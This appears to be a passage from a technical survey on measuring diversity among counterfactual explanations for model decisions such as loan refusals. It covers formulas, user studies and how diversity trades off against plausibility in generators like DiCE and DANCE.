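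In 23 of the 33, diversity is explicit, meaning that part of the procedure is designed to produce it, such as a diversity term in the objective or a rerun of the generator with its earlier answers excluded. In the other ten it is incidental, because the search involves chance and repeated runs tend to end in different places, though nothing prevents them from ending in the same place. In *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) worked on a related task, altering an input to reduce the model's uncertainty about it. They started the search from many random points and found that many of the results were redundant.

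An explicit mechanism does not guarantee diverse counterfactuals either. Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, used four generators to produce five counterfactuals each for a 41-year-old in US census data whom the model placed in the lower income group. Laugel and colleagues class one of the generators, Alibi-CFRL, as explicit, but three of its five counterfactuals differed from one another almost only in capital gain, which was $9,484, $9,529 or $9,539.

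### Differences that a person can see

Laugel and colleagues argue that offering a choice of counterfactuals helps only if the user can see how they differ.

Diversity in criteria passes this test only for some criteria. An applicant can see that one counterfactual changes a single feature and another changes four. But if two counterfactuals differ mainly in how dense the data are around them, the applicant sees two lists of numbers and no reason to prefer either. Incidental diversity is doubtful because the explanations may not differ at all.

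Diversity in actions clearly meets a user need, because the applicant can compare two options, such as a shorter term and smaller instalments, and pick the easier one. Laugel and colleagues conclude that diversity in feature values, the most common kind, doesn't meet any need that users have stated. At best, it is a substitute for diversity in actions when the developer doesn't know what users can change. The only exception they make is for debugging.

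Mothilal and colleagues tested something close to that exception with a simulated user. The simulated user is given the original input and up to ten counterfactuals, and predicts that any new case gets the same decision as the nearest of these. Near the original input, its predictions matched the model's decisions about as well as those of LIME, a standard explanation method that fits a simple model to thousands of sampled points.

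The criticism of feature-value diversity is convincing for counterfactuals that change one feature, since the applicant needs only the smallest sufficient change, but it is weaker for those that change several. An applicant could reasonably care whether the bank offers a term of 18 months with instalments at 3 per cent of income or a term of 12 months with instalments at 3.8 per cent, even though both options involve the same two features. Laugel and colleagues reached their conclusion by reasoning about users' needs and left the empirical test to future work.

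### Formulas for a set

Let $x'_1, \dots, x'_k$ be the counterfactuals in a set, each with $m$ features. The most direct measure is the *average pairwise distance*:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{i<j} d(x'_i, x'_j)$$

The number $\binom{k}{2}$ is the number of pairs, which is 3 for three counterfactuals and 10 for five. A variant counts the features that differ and ignores the size of the difference:

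$$\frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}\, m} \sum_{i<j} \sum_{l=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[x'_{il} \ne x'_{jl}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Of the three options with few changes that the tenant received, options 1 and 2 differ in three of the 20 features (term, instalments and age), and each of the other two pairs differs in two. The score is therefore 7/60, or about 0.12. This count comes closer to measuring diversity in actions than distance does, but it treats the difference between capital gains of $9,484 and $9,529 the same as the difference between $0 and $100,000.

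*Determinantal diversity* scores the whole set at once. It first converts each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1 and arranges the similarities in a square matrix $K$:

$$K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(x'_i, x'_j)}, \qquad \text{diversity} = \det(K)$$

Each example has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the diagonal is all ones. For two examples with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$. At distance 1 the similarity is 1/2 and the score is 0.75. The score is 0.94 at distance 3 and 0.99 at distance 10. Moving the examples further apart soon adds almost nothing to this score, whereas average pairwise distance keeps rising at the same rate.

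For larger sets, we can picture each example as an arrow of length 1, with a small angle between similar examples. The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the arrows span. If two arrows coincide, the box is flat and the determinant is zero, however different the other examples are.

Mothilal and colleagues used this score in their generator DiCE, and newer methods still use it. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) converts it to a penalty, $1 - \det(K)$, and adds a millionth to each diagonal entry because determinants are numerically unstable when examples are nearly identical. *GradCFA* (2026) uses the same similarity formula and maximises the determinant alongside its other objectives.

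*Coverage* looks at each feature separately. In the version that Ley and colleagues use, it adds the largest increase and the largest decrease from the original input $x$, then averages over the features:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{l=1}^{m} \Big( \max_j\,(x'_j - x)_l + \max_j\,(x - x'_j)_l \Big)$$

The original input cancels out of this expression, which leaves the average range of the features across the set. Two examples are enough for the maximum score. For handwritten digits, one entirely black image and one entirely white image achieve it.

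When the model chooses between many classes, a set can also vary in the labels it receives. If there are $c$ classes and $p_j$ is the share of examples in class $j$, then two possible scores are

$$\frac{\text{number of distinct labels}}{c} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{1}{\log c} \sum_{j} p_j \log p_j$$

The second is the *entropy* of the labels, which is highest when the examples are spread evenly over the classes. If a smudged digit could be a seven or a nine, a generator might return ten clearer versions. The distinct-label score is 0.2 whether these are nine sevens and one nine or five of each, but the entropy is 0.14 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. Neither score is useful for the loan example, because every valid counterfactual has the label "approved".

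### Near-duplicates, outliers and set size

These formulas can disagree sharply about the same set. The table applies three of them to small sets that differ in a single feature.

| Values of the feature | Average pairwise distance | Coverage | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.94 |
| 0, 1.5, 3 | 2.0 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 0, 3, 6 | 4.0 | 6 | 0.87 |
| 0, 0.1, 10 | 6.7 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 0, 0.1, 100 | 66.7 | 100 | 0.17 |

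The set 0, 3, 6 has three clearly different values, while 0, 0.1, 10 has two near-duplicates and an outlier. The second set nevertheless scores higher on both average distance and coverage, and moving its outlier from 10 to 100 multiplies both scores by ten. The determinant is far higher for the evenly spaced set and barely changes when the outlier moves. A generator that maximises average distance can therefore raise its score by producing extreme examples, which are often implausible.

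The problem also arises without an outlier. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, placed 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The average distance between points is highest, at 0.91, when each corner holds four identical points. A regular grid of 16 different points averages only 0.71.

The determinant is a poor way to compare sets of different sizes. Adding 1.5 to the set {0, 3} gives the user another option, but lowers the determinant from 0.94 to 0.70. Adding the more distant value 6 instead also lowers it, to 0.87. No addition can raise the determinant, because a new example always has some similarity to those already present. Average distance falls when 1.5 is added but rises when 6 is added.

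*An axiomatic approach to diversity* (2011) lists as a basic requirement that adding a new member must increase diversity. Neither the determinant nor the average distance meets this requirement. Ley and colleagues took 100 generated examples and scored the first example, then the first two, and so on. The determinant, the average distance and the label entropy sometimes fell as the set grew, but coverage and the number of distinct labels never did.

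Researchers who measure diversity with a determinant should compare only sets of the same size, because a generator that returns two options will tend to score higher than one that returns five. Many generators also start to repeat examples as the requested number grows, as Laugel and colleagues note.

### Invalid members and rescaled features

None of the distance-based formulas includes the model's decision, so a failed counterfactual can raise the score. Suppose the value 10 in the set 0, 0.1, 10 does not lead to approval. The average distance is still 6.7, but the applicant's two usable options are only 0.1 apart.

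The remedy is to remove invalid examples and duplicates before measuring diversity, and to report how many remain. Mothilal and colleagues count only unique valid examples and divide by the number requested. This makes a large difference on the reoffending dataset COMPAS, where most of the second-best method's counterfactuals were invalid or duplicates when ten were requested. Yuan and colleagues use a much looser test, in which a generator succeeds for a person if at least one of its five counterfactuals is valid. They report no diversity score, although they chose the generators for their ability to produce diverse sets.

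Distance-based diversity scores, like proximity scores, depend on how the features are scaled. DiCE rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 when it generates counterfactuals, but Mothilal and colleagues evaluate the results with distances divided by the median absolute deviation. The same counterfactuals can score very differently on the two scales. Suppose terms range over 60 months and their median absolute deviation is six months. Two counterfactuals 12 months apart are then 0.2 apart on the first scale and 2 apart on the second. If they differ in nothing else, the determinant is 0.31 on the first scale and 0.89 on the second.

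Changing the unit can reverse a ranking. Suppose one set has loan amounts of 200, 300 and 400 marks and another has 200, 230 and 1,230 marks. With amounts in hundreds of marks, the determinants are 0.56 and 0.40, so the first, evenly spaced set ranks as more diverse. With amounts in thousands, they are 0.030 and 0.043, and the second set ranks higher. *An axiomatic approach to diversity* treats this kind of dependence as a defect, because a comparison of how widely the stars in two galaxies are scattered should not depend on whether distances are in light-years or kilometres. Average distance avoids the problem when all features change scale together, but not when only some do.

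### The search for a sound measure

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three axioms that any diversity measure should satisfy for sets of a fixed size. *Monotonicity* requires the score to rise whenever some distances between members grow and none shrink. *Uniqueness* requires it to fall when a copy of one member replaces a different member. *Continuity* requires small changes in distance to change the score only slightly. They examined more than a dozen measures, including average distance and the determinant, and none satisfied all three axioms.

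Their example against the determinant has three objects with pairwise similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Raising the first similarity to 0.3 should reduce diversity, but the determinant rises from 0.278 to 0.312. The example does not apply directly to counterfactuals. With the similarity $1/(1+d)$, it would require distances of 4, 0.67 and 0.43, but under an ordinary distance two objects cannot be 4 apart when the path through the third is only 1.1 long. With this similarity, an ordinary distance and three distinct counterfactuals, moving two apart while the other distances stay fixed always raises the determinant.

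With four counterfactuals, the determinant can again rise when two of them move closer together. If one pair is 1 apart and every other pair is 0.5 apart, moving the first pair to 0.9 apart raises the determinant from 0.1204 to 0.1210. This effect is small, and the determinant's dependence on set size and distance scale matters more when comparing sets of counterfactuals.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three axioms, but both are NP-hard to compute, which in practice rules them out for large sets. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, found one that a computer can handle, provided that the distances are ordinary straight-line ones. They place a hill with a volume of 1 over each example and measure the total volume that the hills occupy, counting any overlap once. The score is 1 if all the examples coincide and approaches the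 number of distinct examples as they move apart. If the examples lie along a line with gaps $\Delta_i$ between neighbours, the score is

$$1 + \sum_i \frac{\Delta_i}{\sqrt{\Delta_i^2 + 4\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the hills. With $\sigma = 1$, the set 0, 3 scores 1.83, and adding the value 1.5 raises the score to 2.20. The evenly spaced set 0, 3, 6 scores 2.66, well above the 2.03 for 0, 0.1, 10. A user can read these numbers as roughly how many separate options each set contains.

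The analyst still has to choose $\sigma$, which sets how far apart two examples must be to count as different. With $\sigma = 10$, the evenly spaced set scores 1.30 and the set with the outlier scores 1.45, so the ranking reverses. Ban and colleagues give exact algorithms for up to three dimensions. In higher dimensions, they estimate the volume by random sampling, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of examples and dimensions.

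### Whether several explanations help people

All these formulas assume that a varied set is better for the user than a single example. Laugel and colleagues support this with research on teaching and medicine. In one study they cite, medical students who learned a complex concept through a single analogy were at high risk of misunderstanding it, and several carefully chosen analogies reduced that risk. They also cite work suggesting that doctors need more than one explanation to diagnose well. This evidence is indirect, since an analogy for how the heart works has little in common with a list of altered loan applications.

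In *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on counterfactuals themselves. They recruited 112 people with little knowledge of AI or finance and analysed the answers of 109. *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems* (Bove, 2023) gives the fullest account of the experiment.

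Participants read about Swann, a 26-year-old freelance designer whose loan application had failed. The researchers had trained a model on the German Credit data and used DiCE to generate 23 counterfactuals, each of which changed at most two features. One group saw a single counterfactual, and a second saw all 23 on a grid of cards. A third group saw the same 23 cards with aids for comparing them, including a feasibility rating on each card and filters that could, for example, keep only the nearest counterfactual for each combination of altered features.

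The researchers measured understanding by asking participants to judge statements, such as the claim that the model would have approved a loan with a term ten months shorter. The comparison with the single-example group used seven statements that all three groups could judge.

| | One example | 23 examples | 23 examples with comparison aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 7 | 4.16 | 5.14 | 5.00 |
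| Average satisfaction | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Participants who called the explanation complex | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Participants who said they were dissatisfied | 27 | 19 | 19 |

Both groups with 23 examples understood significantly more than the group with one. The gain of nearly one correct answer in seven is substantial, at about 0.7 standard deviations. According to the conference paper's abstract, multiple examples also raised satisfaction, but in Bove's thesis that difference is statistically significant only for the version with comparison aids. The aids did not improve understanding. On all 14 statements, the groups with 23 examples scored 9.78 without the aids and 9.66 with them.

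Participants' written answers suggest one reason more examples helped. Of those who saw a single counterfactual, 21 added explanations of their own, such as that Swann should open a savings account or find a guarantor, compared with 15 in the group with 23 plain cards and 11 in the group with the aids.

The experiment varied the number of examples, not how much they differed, so it does not show that diversity helps. Bove chose the word "plural" instead of "diverse" for this reason. A set of 23 near-duplicates might have worked less well, or participants might have learned just as much from it about what a counterfactual is. The examples were also of uneven quality. Bove acknowledges that DiCE did not suit the study's type of model, and at least one counterfactual required an unrealistically large change in the loan amount.

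*Choice overload* is the worry that people with too many options choose badly or give up. Bove cites earlier research in which too much information in explanations reduced trust or caused confusion. There were signs of the same problem in the Swann study, where complaints about complexity nearly doubled when participants saw 23 examples. One participant described the cards as scattered all over the interface, and another said their accumulation made the platform hard to use.

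Fifteen participants across the two groups with 23 examples also misread the set as a list of instructions, thinking they could combine changes from different cards. One of them recommended a smaller loan, a new job and a ten-year wait, although each came from a different counterfactual that was sufficient by itself. An applicant who made this mistake would do far more than necessary, and if the model's decision boundary is curved, the combination might not even lead to approval.

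The comparison aids may have made choosing easier. Ten people who had them picked out the most feasible examples, compared with four who saw the plain cards. But nobody in the study had to choose an action and accept its consequences, so the results are better evidence about understanding than about overload. Bove suggests repeating the experiment with fewer examples. To isolate the effect of diversity, researchers would also have to show two groups the same number of counterfactuals and vary only how much the counterfactuals differ from one another.

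## Why more of one can mean less of the other

Suppose a bank finds that some of the counterfactuals it sends to refused applicants are unrealistic, so it makes its plausibility test stricter. It now has fewer examples to choose from and may have to give up some variety. This reasoning makes so few assumptions that it applies to every generator, but it shows only that variety may fall, not that it must.

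### The shrinking set

A plausibility test admits some points and rejects others. With Artelt and Hammer's minimum density $\delta$, the admissible counterfactuals are

$$A(\delta) = \{\, x' : f(x') = y' \text{ and } p(x', y') \ge \delta \,\}$$

Raising $\delta$ can remove points from this set but never add any, because a point that passes a higher threshold also passes any lower one. For example, a point with a density of 0.3 passes at a threshold of 0.2 but fails at 0.4.

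The bank shows the applicant $k$ members of $A(\delta)$, and some formula $D$ scores their diversity. The greatest diversity the bank could attain is

$$D^*(\delta) = \max \{\, D(S) : S \subseteq A(\delta),\ |S| = k \,\}$$

Every set that the bank could choose under a strict threshold is also available under a looser one, so as $\delta$ rises, $D^*$ can only stay level or fall. It stays level if at least one of the most diverse sets under the looser threshold also passes the stricter one.

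The argument holds for any diversity formula, as long as the formula and the number of examples stay the same. It also holds for rules instead of densities, because a new rule can only exclude points. The argument works in reverse too. If a bank requires more diversity, it rules out some sets, so the most plausible set that remains can't be more plausible than before.

The argument doesn't show that the fall is large, or that actual generators are near the limit. A generator that returns three near-duplicates has diversity far below $D^*$, and a better search could offer the applicant more variety even under a stricter test.

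### Two correlated features

An example with two features, income and savings, shows how large the fall can be. Both are standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, so people with high incomes nearly always have high savings. The model approves anyone whose two values sum to at least 2, so it refuses an applicant at the mean, (0, 0). The nearest valid point is (1, 1).

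The *squared Mahalanobis distance* measures how unusual a combination of values is, given the correlation. Artelt and Hammer's ellipsoids set a limit on the same quantity, which here equals

$$M^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}$$

where 1.8 is twice the correlation and 0.19 is one minus its square. The result is 1.05 for (1, 1), but 21.05 for (2, 0) and (0, 2), the points that the applicant would reach by raising only income or only savings. If the features follow a joint bell curve, 59 per cent of applicants are more unusual than (1, 1), and about 1 in 37,000 are more unusual than (2, 0).

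The lender might now require $M^2$ to be at most 4, a test that about 86 per cent of applicants would pass. Points on the decision boundary have the form $(1+t,\ 1-t)$, where $M^2 = 1.05 + 20t^2$. So $t$ must lie between -0.38 and 0.38, and the two most distant counterfactuals on the boundary are (1.38, 0.62) and (0.62, 1.38), which are 1.09 apart. If the features were uncorrelated, $M^2$ would be $2 + 2t^2$, and the lender could offer (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are 2.83 apart.

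| Limit on $M^2$ | Applicants within the limit | Greatest distance on the boundary, correlation 0.9 | Greatest distance on the boundary, no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 0.62 | 0 |
| 4 | 86% | 1.09 | 2.83 |
| 9 | 99% | 1.78 | 5.29 |
| 21.05 | all but 1 in 37,000 | 2.83 | 8.73 |

In both cases, the attainable distance shrinks as the limit gets stricter. Correlation usually reduces this distance, but increases it at the strictest limit. People whose income and savings are both one standard deviation above the mean are more typical when the two features rise together, so a small region around (1, 1) still meets the limit.

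The apparent size of the loss depends on the diversity formula. At a limit of 4, correlation reduces the greatest distance by 62 per cent, from 2.83 to 1.09. The determinant for the same pairs falls by only 17 per cent, from 0.93 to 0.77.

Counterfactuals need not lie exactly on the boundary. If the lender also considers points beyond it, the greatest distance at a limit of 4 rises to about 1.46, between (0.62, 1.38) and (1.99, 1.89). But the second point is almost twice as far from the applicant as (1, 1) and requires much more of both income and savings, so it is hardly a new option. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) found the same trade-off when it tested a generator with and without a step that minimises distance from the original input. Without that step, the sets were more diverse but further from the input.

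### Rewards for distance push outwards

Most generators search for examples by adding rewards, and a reward for distance between examples tends to push them off the data manifold. Few set a hard limit on plausibility and then maximise diversity exactly within it.

If all the examples but one are fixed, the sum of the free example's distances to the others is greatest, along any line segment, at one of the segment's ends. The search can therefore always increase the sum by moving that example outwards until it meets a limit. *FPT Algorithms for Diverse Collections of Hitting Sets* (2019) points out that any locally best arrangement must therefore put every example on the edge of the permitted region. Without a plausibility test, that edge is just the highest and lowest values that the search allows.

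The problem remains when examples are selected from real records. *Diversity maximization in doubling metrics* (2018) proves that, for three diversity scores that add up distances, the most diverse selection always includes every record beyond a certain radius from one of its members. If a typing error in a bank's data gives someone a hundred times their real income, the most diverse selection will probably include that record.

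*Streaming algorithms for robust max-min diversification* (2026) deals with this by setting aside a fixed number of outliers, the records furthest from their nearest neighbours, and selecting records from the rest to maximise the smallest distance between any two. But the method doesn't distinguish errors from unusual people, so it may also discard a genuine applicant's record because their circumstances are rare.

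The push matters more when features are strongly related. In the example with income and savings, a step away from the mean adds 19 times as much to $M^2$ when it goes against the correlation as when it follows it. Real data with 20 features can have many such relations, and a generator that optimizes only for distance is not constrained to follow them.

Determinantal diversity hardly rises once the examples are well apart, so it puts less pressure on them to spread further. Even a modest penalty for moving away from the original input soon outweighs the gain in diversity.

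### Rewards for density pull inwards

Rewarding density has the opposite effect. In the two-feature example, a search for the densest valid point ends at (1, 1) wherever it starts. It also ends there for every other refused applicant, so someone with a high income and no savings would get the same target as someone with savings and little income.

*CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in PPCEF, a generator from *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024). PPCEF requires counterfactuals to have a minimum density. It estimates density with a normalising flow, a generative model that can compute exactly the density it assigns to any point. Furman and colleagues call the search "mode-seeking" and observe that it converges to a single counterfactual. The density requirement may not be the only cause, since any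 search for the one best solution to a fixed problem should keep returning that solution.

*DisC Diversity* (2012) compares methods for choosing a few records to represent a dataset. Maximizing the total distance between the chosen records selected mostly points on the outskirts of the data. K-medoids, which minimizes the average distance from each record to the nearest chosen one, selected only central points, so neither method covered the whole dataset.

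The examples with the highest density may not even be realistic. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports a search for the images to which these models assign the highest density. The results were blurry or cartoon-like and had much less detail than ordinary samples, although the training data contained no cartoons. Rewarding density strongly enough can therefore reduce both diversity and realism.

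A plausibility threshold is safer for diversity than a plausibility reward, because once an example passes the threshold, moving it closer to the centre doesn't improve its score. *ExDBSCAN* (2026) generates counterfactuals for DBSCAN, an algorithm that builds clusters by linking points in crowded areas. It chooses points from the dense part of the target cluster and spreads them out like electric charges repelling one another. Its determinants, which measure diversity, were typically 5 to 20 times those of general-purpose generators. The gap is probably exaggerated because those generators didn't account for how DBSCAN links points, but the result shows that dense regions can be wide enough for varied examples.

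### Classes with several clusters

If approved applicants form several separate groups, the conflict might seem to disappear. The bank could take one counterfactual from the middle of each group, and these would be both typical and far apart.

This works only while every group contains examples above the density threshold. Take the earlier case, in which 90 per cent of approved applicants are salaried, 10 per cent are self-employed, and the centres of the two groups are 10 units apart. Suppose each group has a standard deviation of 1 on each of two features. As the threshold rises, the greatest distance between two admissible examples falls gradually to about 12.1, when the threshold reaches the density at the centre of the self-employed group. Any further increase excludes that whole group, and the greatest distance drops at once to about 4.2.

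The drop in diversity comes when the threshold excludes a fifth of approved applicants, which is not especially strict. Artelt and Hammer's median threshold excludes half, and would leave only salaried applicants here, with counterfactuals at most 2.5 apart. With several clusters, diversity therefore falls later but more suddenly, and the smallest group is excluded first.

The trade-off also depends on the number of examples. With two groups and three counterfactuals, at least two must come from the same group, where making them more different can make them less plausible. A salaried applicant may also have little use for even a typical example from the self-employed group.

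Some generators discard varied counterfactuals that they have already computed. Artelt and Hammer's solver, for example, finds counterfactuals for separate clusters but keeps only the closest one. A bank could show the applicant several of these without computing any more. It would still have to check for near-duplicates, because a fitted mixture sometimes uses two overlapping clusters to describe one real group.

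### Generators that improve on both

A generator that is far from the limit can gain diversity and plausibility at the same time. Furman, Marszalek and colleagues (2025) seemed to find this in *DiCoFlex*. Their generator learns from training cases paired with their nearest neighbours in the target class, then samples new cases that resemble those neighbours. They compared it with DiCE (Mothilal and colleagues) and C-CHVAE, which searches a latent space.

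On four of five datasets, DiCoFlex was better than DiCE and C-CHVAE on both diversity and the local outlier factor, a measure of plausibility for which lower is better. On bank marketing data, for example, its local outlier factor was 0.28, compared with 0.84 for DiCE and 0.78 for C-CHVAE. On the fifth dataset, Give Me Some Credit, it was more diverse but less plausible than the other two.

The same group tested DiCoFlex again in the CounterFlowNet experiments, using a version of DiCE that searches among real cases. The table shows outlier scores (lower is better) and average distances between counterfactuals (higher means more diverse).

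| Dataset | DiCE: outlier score | DiCoFlex: outlier score | DiCE: diversity | DiCoFlex: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Bank marketing | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Credit card default | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Lending Club | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

This time DiCoFlex was more diverse and less plausible than DiCE on all five datasets. The two experiments measured diversity differently, but the new version of DiCE probably explains most of the reversal, because it uses real cases, which are hard to beat on plausibility. DiCoFlex was still both more diverse and more plausible than C-CHVAE on two datasets, Give Me Some Credit and Lending Club. So when one generator does better on both criteria, the reason may be that the other generator is weak rather than that the criteria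 don't conflict.

Furman and colleagues also varied the importance of proximity in their newer generator, CounterFlowNet. When proximity mattered less, the counterfactuals became more diverse but less plausible, so one property can rise as the other falls even when a developer adjusts neither directly.

### The cost of strict rules

*Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) measured how diversity changes when every counterfactual must obey a list of rules. Each rule forbids a combination of values. Some apply to single records, such as a rule that nobody under 17 has a doctorate. Others compare the counterfactual with existing records, such as a rule that a flat with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another can't have a smaller floor area.

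Their method starts with counterfactuals from DiCE and uses a solver to move each one to the nearest point that satisfies all the rules. If the move reverses the model's decision, the method returns the point to DiCE as a new starting point. The table compares sets of five counterfactuals from DiCE alone and from the full method.

| Dataset | Determinant: DiCE | Determinant: with rules | Average distance: DiCE | Average distance: with rules |
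|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.976 | 0.959 | 21.71 | 16.13 |
| New York housing | 0.979 | 0.913 | 38.64 | 21.40 |
| Tax | 0.886 | 0.881 | 8.23 | 7.99 |
| Census | 0.989 | 0.989 | 28.76 | 29.45 |

Asael and colleagues conclude from the determinants that realism reduces diversity only slightly, by 7 per cent on the housing data and under 2 per cent elsewhere. But the average distances fell by 45 per cent on the housing data and 26 per cent on Adult. The determinant changes little at distances this large because it is already close to its maximum of 1.

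Some of the lost distance was not worth having. Between 56 and 100 per cent of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one rule, depending on the dataset, and on the housing data DiCE often overshot and produced impossible homes. The reward for diversity doesn't fully explain these failures. On Adult, the researchers also tried four generators designed for plausibility, including C-CHVAE, and every counterfactual they checked broke a rule.

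A generator can also be far from the limit, as it was on the housing data. The solver at first tended to move different counterfactuals to nearly the same point, and the determinant was only 0.714. The researchers then required each new point to differ from every earlier one by more than one median absolute deviation in at least two features. This raised the determinant to 0.913 without breaking any rules. The average distance hardly changed, but the distance between the closest pair grew from 3.2 to 5.1, so the improvement came from separating near-duplicates.

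On the Census data, the average distance rose slightly when the rules were added. This is consistent with the shrinking-set argument, which limits only the best possible set, because DiCE had not found that set.

### How DANCE combines the two goals

DANCE is a generator that Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*. They developed it with Freshmail, an email marketing company, to suggest improvements to campaigns that few recipients opened.

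DANCE first needs a graph with arrows from features to the features that depend on them. Experts can draw it, or the DirectLiNGAM algorithm can estimate it from data. DirectLiNGAM uses each feature in turn to predict the others and looks for one that is statistically independent of the prediction errors. It puts that feature at the top of the graph and repeats the process with the rest. If an expert's arrow contradicts an estimated one, DANCE keeps the expert's.

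The plausibility penalty measures how far each feature of a counterfactual is from the value that its *parents*, the features with arrows pointing to it, would predict:

$$L_{\text{plaus}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( x'_i - \sum_{p \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} w_{p \to i}\, x'_p \Big)^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of features, $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of parents of feature $i$, and $w_{p \to i}$ is the strength of the arrow from $p$ to $i$.

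In the two-feature example, the graph could have one arrow of strength 0.9 from income to savings. Income has no parents, so the formula predicts 0 for it, and the penalty is half of $x_1^2 + (x_2 - 0.9x_1)^2$. The squared Mahalanobis distance can be written almost the same way, as $x_1^2 + (x_2 - 0.9x_1)^2/0.19$. DANCE's penalty doesn't divide the second term by 0.19, so it is much smaller for combinations that break a tight relation. It is also 3.6 for (2, 0) but 2.0 for (0, 2), even though both are equally unusual.

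For nonlinear relations, DANCE can instead divide each feature into bins and estimate the probability of each bin given the bins of the feature's parents. The penalty is then the average negative logarithm of these probabilities.

The search minimises a joint loss:

$$L = \max\Big[0,\ \max_{c \ne d}\,(\hat P_c - \hat P_d)\Big] + \lambda\,\big(\omega_d L_{\text{div}} + \omega_x L_{\text{prox}} + \omega_s L_{\text{spars}} + \omega_p L_{\text{plaus}}\big)$$

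$\hat P_d$ is the probability that the model gives to the desired class, and $\hat P_c$ is its probability for another class. The first term is zero once the desired class is the most likely one. $L_{\text{div}}$ is one minus the determinant, $L_{\text{spars}}$ is the share of features that change, and $L_{\text{prox}}$ is one minus the weighted cosine similarity between the counterfactual and the original. Cosine similarity compares only the proportions between values, so doubling every value of the original would leave $L_{\text{prox}}$ at zero. The $\omega$ weights set the importance of each goal, and $\lambda$ scales all four.

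DANCE begins with a pool of real cases and samples from the graph, then concentrates later trials in areas where earlier ones scored well. It finds one counterfactual at a time and compares each with those it has already chosen, so diversity affects the choice only from the second counterfactual onward.

### Eight methods on 140 datasets

Bobek and colleagues compared DANCE with seven other methods on 140 public datasets. They asked each method for three counterfactuals per input, gave all of DANCE's goals equal weight and used DirectLiNGAM to estimate every graph. The table shows each method's average rank over the datasets, where 1 is best and 8 is worst.

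| Method | Diversity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 2.96 | 5.92 |
| DiCE | 3.44 | 4.33 |
| LORE | 3.92 | 5.21 |
| DANCE | 4.34 | 2.54 |
| CEGP (Van Looveren and Klaise) | 4.57 | 4.24 |
| CEM | 4.88 | 6.14 |
| LUX | 4.92 | 3.55 |
| CFNOW | 6.97 | 4.06 |

Wachter and colleagues' method came first on diversity and next to last on plausibility. DANCE came first on plausibility and fourth on diversity, significantly behind Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE. Bobek and colleagues see a trade-off in these results, especially in the rankings of Wachter and colleagues' method.

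However, Wachter and colleagues' method accounts for most of the pattern. Across all eight methods, the correlation between the two columns is −0.29, which is weak for so few methods. Without Wachter and colleagues' method, it is only −0.06. CEM did poorly on both criteria, so a user who switched from CEM to DiCE would probably gain on both.

The winner's diversity may also have been of limited use. Wachter and colleagues' method returns one counterfactual, so the researchers ran it three times and relied on chance for variety. It also ranked last on validity, proximity and sparsity. If the diversity scores include failed counterfactuals, some of its lead may come from examples that no applicant could use. CFNOW also needed reruns and came last on diversity, which would make sense if its search kept finding the same counterfactual.

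The plausibility ranks favour DANCE because they use the same penalty that DANCE minimises. Researchers in this field often evaluate their methods with metrics they chose themselves. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that studies of new methods generally show them outperforming older ones on selected metrics.

LUX returns only real records, which Bobek and colleagues describe as always plausible, yet its average rank on plausibility was a full place worse than DANCE's. Real records scatter around the relations in the graph, while DANCE can place its examples almost exactly on them, so the penalty partly favours examples that are more regular than real data.

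Ranks also don't show the size of the differences. A method that wins by a thousandth on every dataset gets the same average rank as one that wins by a wide margin, so readers can't tell from the table how much diversity a user would give up by choosing DANCE.

### DANCE without its plausibility penalty

Bobek and colleagues also ran DANCE on the same datasets without the plausibility penalty. This comparison is better evidence of a conflict than the ranks, because the two versions differ only in the penalty. With the penalty, plausibility was about 20 per cent higher, but diversity and sparsity were visibly worse. The model's confidence in the new decisions was also about 10 per cent lower. Validity stayed the same, and proximity changed little.

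The researchers attribute the losses to the graph. If a counterfactual changes one feature, the features that depend on it have to change too, which reduces sparsity. The graph also makes some areas hard to explore, which reduces diversity.

With a perfect search, adding a penalty to the joint loss can't improve the combined score on the other goals, but it needn't reduce diversity. It could, for example, worsen only proximity. The fall in diversity across a large and mixed collection of datasets is therefore informative. The 20 per cent gain in plausibility is less informative, because it again comes from DANCE's own penalty.

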